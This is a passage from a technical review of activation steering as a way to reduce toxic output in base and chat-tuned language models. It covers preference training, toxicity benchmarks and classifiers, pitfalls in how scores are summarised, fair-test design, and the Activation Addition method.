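# Reducing Toxic Output by Activation Steering in Base and Chat-Tuned Language Models

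## Activation steering, toxic output, and the two kinds of model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation before it produces the next word. Steering edits the activations while the model is writing and leaves its weights, the parameters set during training, unchanged.

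Researchers often use activation steering to make a model's output less toxic. In this literature, text is toxic if a classifier or human rater judges it rude, disrespectful, hateful or likely to drive people out of a conversation. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model the first halves of sentences, have it complete them with and without steering, and compare the toxicity of the two sets of completions.

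Most of these experiments have used base models, which are trained only to predict text. The assistants that people talk to are chat-tuned models, which are base models that a developer has trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to avoid harmful replies. Chat-tuned models tend to write much less toxic text even without steering, so a steering method has less to remove. This also makes a low toxicity score harder to interpret, since a chat-tuned model and a steered base model may have the same score for quite different reasons.

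### How a base model comes to write toxic text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that these probabilities fit a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. This objective treats toxic text like any other text, so if people online often follow a certain kind of opening with abuse, a model that predicts well has to give abuse a substantial probability there.

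Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, showed that this happens even after harmless openings, and they found a good deal of offensive text in the web data behind several models of the time. For more direct evidence, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on web documents that a classifier had rated non-toxic. The share of harmless openings for which it wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 48% to 23%. Using toxic documents instead raised the share from 48% to 77%. So the training text matters a great deal, though 23% is still a lot for a model that has just been trained on non-toxic text.

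Some of the prompts that led every tested model to produce toxic output were innocuous except for an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". This is about what one would expect from a text predictor, since a quotation mark makes speech likely to follow, and speech in web text is sometimes offensive.

### What chat tuning adds

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base model and a chat-tuned model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt as it would a web page, supplying George W. Bush and then going on to mention an executive order, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, the chat-tuned model, treats the prompt as a question, so it names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

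The method for turning a base model into a chat-tuned one goes back largely to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors first wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those replies, using about 13,000 training prompts. This step, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. The contractors then ranked several of the model's replies to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers had the language model reply to another 31,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning to adjust its weights so that it favoured replies the reward model scored highly.

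Lambert points out that instruction tuning trains a model token by token on examples of what to write, while preference training compares whole replies. Each comparison includes a reply that the model should become less likely to give. This gives preference training an advantage in reducing toxicity, because good demonstrations never contain the toxic text a model should avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the preference step without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a standard assumption about human choices: the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂, given prompt x, is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here r is an unobserved reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They also keep the usual aim of preference training, which is to raise the reward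 while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference model (normally the instruction-tuned one). That problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the ideal trained model gives to reply y, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, and Z(x) drops out when one takes the difference between two replies. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l:

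−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected reply higher.

The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities and never sets one to zero, so it can make toxic replies rare but can't eliminate them. Suppose the reference model gives toxic and polite replies to a prompt at odds of 1 to 99, and the reward of the toxic ones is lower by 3β. The odds of a toxic reply shrink by a factor of about twenty, to roughly 1 in 2,000. A different prompt may start with much higher odds of a toxic reply. Real training only approximates this solution, so the arithmetic illustrates what preference training aims at and is not a measurement of any model.

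Current chat-tuning recipes combine several stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how OLMo 2, an open model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. "Chat-tuned" can therefore refer to different training methods, and two chat-tuned models may not have learned to avoid toxic text in the same way or to the same degree.

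### Where steering acts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. This vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each component of the network takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it, which is why *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that the layers share.

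Attention heads and feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, read from the stream and write to it. Attention heads gather information from the streams at earlier positions and write it into the current one. Feed-forward layers work only on the current position (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token. Because components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that a researcher inserts at one layer stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

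In its simplest and most common form, steering is a single addition:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v has as many entries as h (1,600 in GPT-2-XL), and its direction represents some property of text. The number c is the steering strength, and h′ is the edited vector that the next part of the network receives. To get v, researchers usually run contrasting texts through the model, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, and subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. If v points from toxic towards non-toxic, a positive c should lower toxicity and a negative c should raise it.

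The formula doesn't specify which layers and tokens to edit or how to choose c. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers. Some of the methods it covers edit one layer, while others edit nearly all of them, and some act at every token, while others act only at the last token of the prompt. Acting at every token or using a larger c can be more effective, but does more damage to the model's other abilities. Some methods let c depend on the text so far. An important case is c = −(h·v)/(v·v), which removes the activation's entire component along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

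A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. A linear probe for toxicity computes w·h + b, with learned weights w and a learned offset b, and classifies the text by the sign of the result. If it does well on new text, the layer contains information about toxicity in an accessible form. Probing alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes. A change in the probe's score doesn't prove much about steering either. Replacing h with h′ gives w·h + b + c(w·v), so the score at the steered layer shifts by the same amount for every prompt, regardless of what the model does next.

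### Prompting, decoding and fine-tuning

Steering has three older alternatives. The first, prompting, adds an instruction to the input, for instance to be respectful. This requires no setup, but it relies on the model following instructions. A base model has not been trained to do that and processes the instruction as more text to continue. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) reports a toxicity score of 0.200 for Meta's OPT model with a prompting baseline, compared with 0.134 with no intervention.

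Decoding-time control leaves the model's computation alone and adjusts the token probabilities that come out of it. The crudest version is a list of banned words. A more refined one, which *UniDetox* (2025) uses as a baseline, runs a second model that somebody has deliberately trained on toxic text and scores each candidate token by

(1 + γ)·log p_base − γ·log p_toxic

where γ sets the strength. A token with probability 2% in the base model and 8% in the toxic one falls, at γ = 1, to a quarter of its former weight. The method needs two models at every step. The border with steering is also less clean than the labels suggest. Gehman and colleagues file an early method, PPLM, under decoding, although it works by altering hidden activations with the help of a toxicity classifier; it took 14 seconds per continuation where plain GPT-2 took 0.2. Turner and colleagues count the same method as an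 ancestor of steering.

Fine-tuning, including the preference training described above, changes a model's weights. Some weight changes closely resemble steering. Task arithmetic, another of the baselines in *UniDetox*, trains a copy of the model on toxic text, takes the difference between the new and old weights, and subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights. Steering can also be written as a weight change. Adding a fixed vector at every position has the same effect as a constant term in the layer's own parameters, so the vector could be stored in the weights permanently. Turner and colleagues call such vectors "virtual bias terms". Whether a method changes weights or activations therefore doesn't by itself determine how deeply it changes the model.

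Published comparisons favour steering over prompting, fine-tuning and decoding methods, but the results call for some caution. Wehner and colleagues counted comparisons across many kinds of target behaviour. Representation engineering, their wider term for steering and related weight edits, controlled the target better than prompting in about 75% of comparisons, better than fine-tuning in 72%, and better than decoding methods in five of seven. But most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a new steering method, as Wehner and colleagues warn, and one thorough benchmark in the collection found prompting better at steering concrete content. The few studies that combined any of the four approaches got more control than from any single approach.

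### Why toxicity became a standard test

Detoxification can also mean rewriting an existing rude sentence politely while keeping its meaning. One source of data for this task is *ParaDetox*, a 2022 paper by Logacheva and colleagues that *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) cites. Its method relies on parallel data, which pair toxic sentences with neutral versions of them. A rewriter has to remove the insult and keep the content, whereas a model in a continuation test has no content to preserve and can succeed by changing the subject. A model might be excellent at one task and poor at the other, so rewriting results are weak evidence of how much toxic text a model produces unasked.

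The toxicity test is popular for generation largely because it is convenient. RealToxicityPrompts supplies about 100,000 sentence openings, and automatic classifiers can score thousands of continuations without human readers. Base models also fail the test often enough for an improvement to show. A researcher with a new steering method can quickly get a clear before-and-after number and compare it with those in earlier papers. *GAPS* (2026), which proposes steering only some components of the activation vector, still samples ten continuations per prompt, now from Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-3, and reports the share that a classifier labels toxic.

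The same convenience has led researchers to favour models that readily produce toxic text. Turner and colleagues noted that more recent models are less toxic by default. When a model's toxicity score starts close to zero, a continuation test has little room to show improvement. This floor effect is most likely in chat-tuned models.

### What would count as a change of disposition

A toxicity score describes the text a model produced on certain prompts under certain settings, while a disposition is what the model would tend to do across many circumstances, including ones the test did not sample. How a model or an ordinary object behaves in one situation can differ from its disposition, as when a glass packed in foam survives a fall but is still as fragile as before.

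Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so removing the steering vector restores the original model exactly, with all its dispositions. The weights and the vector together form a different system, which may well have different dispositions. This combined system is the one worth examining, and four questions help to distinguish a change in its dispositions from a change in a sample of its output.

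Average toxicity can fall even if many individual outputs become more toxic, so a lower average does not show that steering will work on a new prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied two chat-tuned models on 40 multiple-choice datasets about traits such as sycophancy. For each question, they measured propensity as the model's score for the answer showing the trait minus its score for the other answer. On several datasets, steering moved propensity in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. They did not test toxic continuations, so this figure does not carry over to toxicity, but the same caution about averages applies. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also notes that an intervention can work for one prompt and fail for another, and that the right strength varies between prompts.

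A second test is whether the effect survives later changes to the model or its use, such as further fine-tuning, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), a long dialogue, or a user who wants abuse. The effect of chat tuning, for example, can depend on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when the prompt told it to be as biased as possible. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to produce biased text. Measuring toxicity only under the respectful prompt would have missed this.

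Steering may remove a model's capacity for toxicity or only leave it unused. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steered a small chat-tuned model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, and then questioned it about toxic concepts. The model still answered coherently, apart from particular toxic words that the steering had disturbed. Such knowledge about toxicity is often worth keeping, even in a model that should not produce toxic text. Rafailov and colleagues make the general point with a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes in order to correct them but should not make them. Still, a model that retains everything it needs to write abuse may write it again once somebody removes or outweighs the steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) observes that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not share one internal representation, so equal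 behaviour does not settle whether the capacity is gone.

The last question is whether steering changes only toxicity. A vector that made a model write about gardening whatever the prompt would lower the toxicity score, and so would one that reduced its output to gibberish. Real side effects are subtler. Wehner and colleagues cite work in which steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and other work in which steering away from harmfulness made it less helpful. Careful studies therefore report other measures too, usually perplexity and sometimes a test of general knowledge. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it tends to rise as output becomes less fluent. Neither measure would detect the problem with the gardening vector, because the model would still write fluent English and might keep all its knowledge.

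## How toxicity is scored and what the scores can show

The result of a continuation test depends on the prompts, on the classifier that scores the continuations, and on how researchers combine the scores into one number. Two papers can therefore report very different results for the same model. A steered model can also get a very low toxicity result because it no longer writes intelligible text.

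### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The usual continuation test uses RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built in 2020 from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only about 2% of those pages were toxic, so a random sample of sentences would have contained few useful prompts. They therefore scored sentences from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored the two halves separately. The 21,744 prompts that scored above 0.5 count as toxic, and 77,272 count as non-toxic.

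Many of the non-toxic prompts are the first halves of toxic sentences. About half of the full sentences scored above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third of them, come from toxic sentences. A base model is likely to continue some of these with abuse, as the original writer did. Results on the non-toxic prompts therefore probably overstate how often a model would turn abusive after a random harmless opening.

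For each prompt, the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one without the prompt. In 2020, the most toxic of GPT-2's 25 continuations scored 0.75 on average after toxic prompts and 0.51 after non-toxic ones. At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger, had similar rates of 87% and 50%. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered GPT-2's rate on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, so the scores depended on more than those words. These figures are for base models from before chat tuning became common and are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the procedure.

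Studies often use a reduced version of RealToxicityPrompts. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, uses 1,000 of the prompts and five continuations of each, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023). *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which proposes a detoxification method, uses about 1,199 prompts selected as especially challenging. Harder prompts raise a model's measured toxicity and give a method more to remove, so two results on RealToxicityPrompts may not be comparable.

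### ToxiGen and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity

A lot of hostile text contains no rude words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, assembled 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, of which 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. GPT-3 wrote the statements. The researchers showed it example sentences of one kind about one group, and it produced more like them. For 14,174 of the statements, they also let a toxicity classifier influence the choice of each token, by giving every candidate a score proportional to

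0.5·log p_LM + 0.5·log p_CLF

Here p_LM is the probability GPT-3 assigns to the token, and p_CLF is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label for the text so far. This favours toxic statements that the classifier labels benign and benign statements that it labels toxic.

Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen mainly to train and test classifiers. Other researchers have used it to test language models by showing a model seven of the statements and asking for another in the same style. This measures whether the model will imitate hostile examples, not how often it produces hostility without them.

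Neither set resembles ordinary use of a chat-tuned model. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) notes that completing sentences from the web, as in RealToxicityPrompts, was a reasonable task for earlier language models, but people give ChatGPT instructions. Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, therefore built Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) from over a million real conversations with 25 models. They used HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from controversial Reddit communities, to find 6,571 opening requests that had drawn hateful replies. They then had five open models answer those requests and used Perspective to score the answers for six attributes, including insult and threat. They kept the 1,000 requests with the highest-scoring answers on each attribute, which came to 2,546 prompts after removing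 duplicates. Some are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Chat-tuned models often produce so little toxic text on other prompts that steering has little to reduce, but TET draws more of it. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 24 out of 100 for toxicity on TET but only 5 on ToxiGen prompts of similar toxicity, and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 23 on TET and 12 on ToxiGen. But Luong and colleagues selected the TET prompts because they had drawn toxic replies, partly from the same models they later tested, so a score of 23 is weak evidence of how toxic a model is in normal use. The ranking of models also depends on the prompts. Orca 2, an open model from Microsoft, scored 42 on the whole set, much worse than ChatGPT, but on 97 prompts that followed one jailbreak template, it scored 26 and ChatGPT scored 58.

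### Four ways to summarise the scores

Suppose a researcher uses N prompts with k continuations each, and s_ij is the score of continuation j of prompt i. There are four common summaries:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts: (1/N)·Σ_i max_j s_ij.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.
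- Mean toxicity is the average of all N·k scores.
- The toxic fraction is the share of all N·k continuations that score above 0.5.

Four toxicity metrics can give four different values for the same texts. In a simple example, a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The continuations of prompt A score 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and those of prompt B score 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, 0.7 and 0.4, which is 0.55. Toxicity probability is 0.5, because one of the two prompts has a continuation that scores above 0.5. Mean toxicity, the average of all eight scores, is 0.256. The toxic fraction is 0.125, because one of the eight continuations scores above 0.5. If four papers each reported a different metric for these texts, a reader who ranked the results together would conclude that the model with the lowest value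 was less than a quarter as toxic as the one with the highest.

The metrics can also disagree about whether steering helped. Suppose a method makes all eight continuations mildly unpleasant, with a score of 0.45 each:

| Metric | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean toxicity | 0.256 | 0.45 |
| Toxic fraction | 0.125 | 0 |

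Three metrics improve, but mean toxicity gets much worse. Which metric matters depends on the application. A developer worried about a single abusive reply would care about maximum toxicity, while one who wants generally pleasant text would care about the mean.

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability also rise with the number of continuations. If each continuation of a prompt has probability p of being toxic, the chance that at least one of k is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2.6%, that chance is 12% for the five continuations in HELM, 23% for ten, and 48% for 25. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts therefore implies that at least 2.6% of its continuations were toxic. The true fraction was probably higher, because some prompts are much more likely than others to produce toxic text.

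Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, measured toxic fractions between 3.0% and 4.3% for four newer models without steering. The choice of metric alone could account for the gap between these figures and GPT-2's 48%, so they do not necessarily show that the newer models are less toxic.

Low toxic fractions are also noisy. The standard error of a fraction p from n independent continuations is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.54 percentage points when 3% of 1,000 continuations are toxic. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated their measurement four times and found a standard deviation of 0.54 points for the model with a 3% toxic fraction. A fall from 3% to 2% in a single run of this size could easily be due to chance.

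### Perspective, open classifiers and language-model judges

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment is close to the one given earlier. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) disagree with this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic.

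The difference can be large. A score of 0.7 that is correct for a set in which half the texts are toxic corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If only 3% of texts are toxic, and the toxic and non-toxic texts each resemble those in Jigsaw's set, the odds for the same text fall to about 7 to 97, a probability of around 7%. Perspective scores also don't measure severity, which is why *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used another scorer. A fall in mean toxicity from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore doesn't show that the text has become half as offensive.

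Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments on two small samples. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on model-written text, which is what continuation tests use it to score. Missing context may be part of the reason. The continuation "and everybody knows it" endorses an insult in the prompt but looks harmless when scored without it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for a 20-token continuation, but a chat-tuned model may write several paragraphs, and the rest would go unscored.

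Open classifiers are the main alternative to Perspective. Many are versions of RoBERTa, a language model, adapted to sort texts into categories. Rodríguez and colleagues used one from the *ParaDetox* work on rewriting rude sentences. Anyone can download and keep such a classifier, so the same text gets the same score years later. Its scores may still be close to Perspective's because the two have related training data. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on comments released for public competitions by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so agreement between Detoxify and Perspective is weak evidence that either is right.

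Other classifiers often disagree with Perspective. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports Cohen's κ for pairs of classifiers, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Most pairs were below 0.20. Perspective and a RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen agreed relatively well, with a κ of 0.33 on RealToxicityPrompts. For comparison, two classifiers that each flag 4 continuations in 100 and label 95 of them the same way would have a κ of 0.35, but on average only one or two of the four continuations flagged by one would also be flagged by the other. Some disagreement is expected because developers built these classifiers for different benchmarks and kinds of harm, but a steering method can therefore look better or worse depending on which classifier scores it.

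The newest option is a language-model judge, a large model that receives a definition of toxicity and rates each text. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, ratings from a small OpenAI model correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and ratings from a small open Google model at 0.72. Comparisons of judges with other scorers have had mixed results. In *Optimus* (2025), classifiers built for the paper from Llama-2-Chat had higher average F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, than Perspective (70%) and OpenAI's moderation service (74.5%). In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), fine-tuned classifiers of the older type did slightly better than language-model judges, and Perspective did no better than chance. These results come from datasets with different ideas of toxicity, so they don't establish an overall ranking.

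*TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as a judge because Perspective can change between versions. Using a judge solves this problem only if the judge stays fixed, and a company can update a hosted chat model as easily as a classifier. A judge's scores also depend on the wording of the toxicity definition in its prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers and ask researchers to publish the prompt and settings of any judge they use.

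### Retraining and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without announcing it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% by these counts (their text gives 49%). The top quarter of the scale, which had contained 25,000 sentences by design, now contained 5,228. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pozzobon (2023) reports that rescoring alone lowered GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.62, a reduction that many researchers would consider a good result for a detoxification method.

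Rescoring also changed how systems compared with each other. In HELM, the toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method then only a few months old, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. But UDDIA compared less favorably with several older methods than it had in its own paper, because rescoring changed the methods' scores by different amounts.

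The problem is most serious when researchers copy older methods' results from earlier papers and score only their own method. If the classifier has since started giving lower toxicity scores, the new method looks better by comparison. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' output and the date they scored it, and to rescore old text whenever they compare it with new text.

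This will no longer be possible with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw will close the service without helping users move to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. If a developer removed all the training text that Perspective flagged and then tested the model with Perspective, the model would get a good score even if much of that text had been wrongly flagged.

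Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. These scores give future researchers a fixed reference for existing texts, but they don't cover what a newly steered model writes in 2027. To compare a later method with current ones, researchers will have to run outputs from both through another classifier, so someone must have kept the older outputs or be able to generate them again. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them.

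### Biased scores and missed hostility

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic just because it names an identity. Later work reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that it also scores African-American English and reclaimed slurs too high. The errors vary by language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of German text. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Nobody outside Jigsaw can say where these errors come from, because Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the training comments or how.

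Classifier bias might do little harm to a comparison if it affects all methods equally, but a steering method can benefit from it. Rodríguez and colleagues, for example, fitted their interventions to toxic and non-toxic comments from one of Jigsaw's datasets. If the toxic comments in such a set mention gay people more often than the non-toxic ones do, a steering vector may make the model less likely to mention gay people. A classifier that treats such mentions as a sign of toxicity would then rate the model's output as less toxic.

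*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect with methods that predate most activation steering. Simple interventions greatly improved the scores on RealToxicityPrompts, but also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification, plausibly because an effective method removes the clear cases first, so false alarms make up more of what the classifier still flags. Pushing the score down further may then mostly suppress harmless text.

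Classifiers also miss a lot of toxic text. Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples of demeaning stereotypes that are stated in calm or even complimentary language and that leading classifiers rate as neutral. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023), language models wrote toxic replies that contained no openly offensive language. Each classifier in the study missed more than half of these replies, from 58% for a language-model judge to 97% for Perspective. The researchers had asked for replies of this kind, so the figures don't show how much toxicity classifiers miss in ordinary continuations. But they suggest that steering results could mislead. A vector derived from crude insults might turn open abuse into insinuation, which would lower the toxicity score even though the text was still hostile.

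### Why broken text scores well

A toxicity classifier detects signs of hostility, so a jumble of unrelated words tends to score low. As Rodríguez and colleagues write, "random sentences are not toxic". In their experiments, one common steering method reduced DeepSeek-7B's toxic fraction from 4.3% to 0.07% while the model's perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000.

Steering is prone to this failure because the researcher sets its strength. In the formula h′ = h + c·v, a moderate c may shift the activation towards non-toxic text. A very large c moves it outside the range that later layers were trained on, and the token probabilities stop making sense. Toxicity can fall in both cases, so a researcher who tries many values of c and picks the one with the lowest toxicity may select the most damaged model.

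Perplexity is the most common safeguard. For a text of n tokens x_1 to x_n, it is

exp(−(1/n)·Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues calculated perplexity on a fixed set of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which shows how much steering damages the model's predictions of ordinary text. A researcher can instead use an unsteered model to calculate the perplexity of the steered model's continuations, which checks the output more directly. But repetitive text can get a misleadingly low perplexity this way, because a phrase that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict.

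Researchers can also test the steered model on an unrelated task. MMLU tests school and professional knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%. A badly damaged model may choose the same letter every time, which would also score near 25%. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) mentions this pattern as a sign of lost coherence. For chat-tuned models, IFEval is more relevant because it tests whether replies follow explicit instructions.

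A model can pass these checks and still write badly. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two chat-tuned models towards various personas and measured MMLU, perplexity and IFEval. For all but one persona, MMLU stayed within 0.5% of its original value, even at strengths where the generated text was already incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relation to coherence, and IFEval declined only modestly. Multiple-choice tests may be insensitive because the model needs to produce only one letter, whereas errors in a long text build on each other. These experiments didn't concern toxicity, but they used the same kind of intervention. A large drop in MMLU is therefore good evidence of damage, but a stable score doesn't show that the text is still readable. A person, or at least a language-model judge, has to rate the continuations themselves for coherence.

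### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test reports both toxicity and output quality for the same model at the same steering strength. The quality measures should include perplexity, a direct rating of coherence, and either MMLU or a test of instruction following. If the measurements come from different strengths, a researcher could report the toxicity of a strongly steered model with the fluency of a weakly steered one.

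Two methods should be compared at the same level of text quality, because each has its own trade-off between toxicity and quality. Suppose that method A lowers the toxic fraction from 4% to 1% but leaves the text only 60% as coherent as before, while method B lowers it to 2% and keeps 95% of the coherence. These figures don't show which method is better. The researcher should reduce the strength of A until it also keeps 95% of the coherence, and then compare the toxic fractions. If A then only lowers the fraction to 3%, B is better at that level of quality. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) follows a similar rule, choosing the strengths with the greatest effect among those that keep at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered baseline. The best evidence would be a curve of toxicity against coherence for each method, since A might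 still be better at 80% coherence.

Even at matched quality, adding the steering vector v might lower toxicity only because any disturbance of the activations could make a model's text blander or change its subject. To check this, researchers can add random vectors of the same length as v at the same layer and strength. If several random vectors lower toxicity as much as v does, deriving v from the contrast between toxic and non-toxic texts contributed nothing to the reduction.

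Reversing the vector gives further information. Let T(c) be the toxic fraction at strength c. The total change T(c) − T(0) is the sum of two parts:

directional part = [T(c) − T(−c)]/2

general part = [T(c) + T(−c)]/2 − T(0)

Suppose the toxic fraction is 4% without steering and 1% with it. If the reversed vector raises the fraction to 9%, the directional part is −4 points and the general part is +1, as one would expect if the vector represents toxicity. If the reversed vector instead lowers the fraction to 2%, the directional part is only −0.5 points and the general part is −2.5, so most of the reduction would have come from disturbing the model in either direction. The split is approximate because a low toxic fraction has more room to rise than to fall. For the same reason, the reversed vector is especially useful when starting toxicity is low, since it can show that a direction affects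 toxicity even when there is almost none to remove.

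## Continuation tests on base models: adding a fixed direction

The simplest steering methods add the same vector to a model's activations whatever the model is writing. Researchers developed the main ones in 2023 and 2024, and those who tested them on toxicity used base models. Newer methods have done better on the same kind of test, so the early scores are mostly of historical interest. But later papers still use the early methods as baselines, and newer methods are designed to fix their weaknesses.

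### Activation Addition

Activation Addition (ActAdd), the method of Turner and colleagues, gets its steering vector from two short prompts that differ in the property of interest. To reduce toxicity, they used "Love" and "Hate". The user also chooses a layer l, a coefficient c, which is the steering strength, and a position a in the text where the addition starts. The method then has four steps:

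1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters layer l.
3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" at each token position, and multiply the differences by c.
4. Run the model on the text it has to continue, add the result to the residual stream entering layer l, starting at position a, and let the later layers work as usual.

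Turner and colleagues always added the vector at the start of the text (a = 1). With one-word prompts, the vector therefore directly changes at most the first few positions and affects later tokens only through attention heads. Adding the vector further along steered more strongly, but changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

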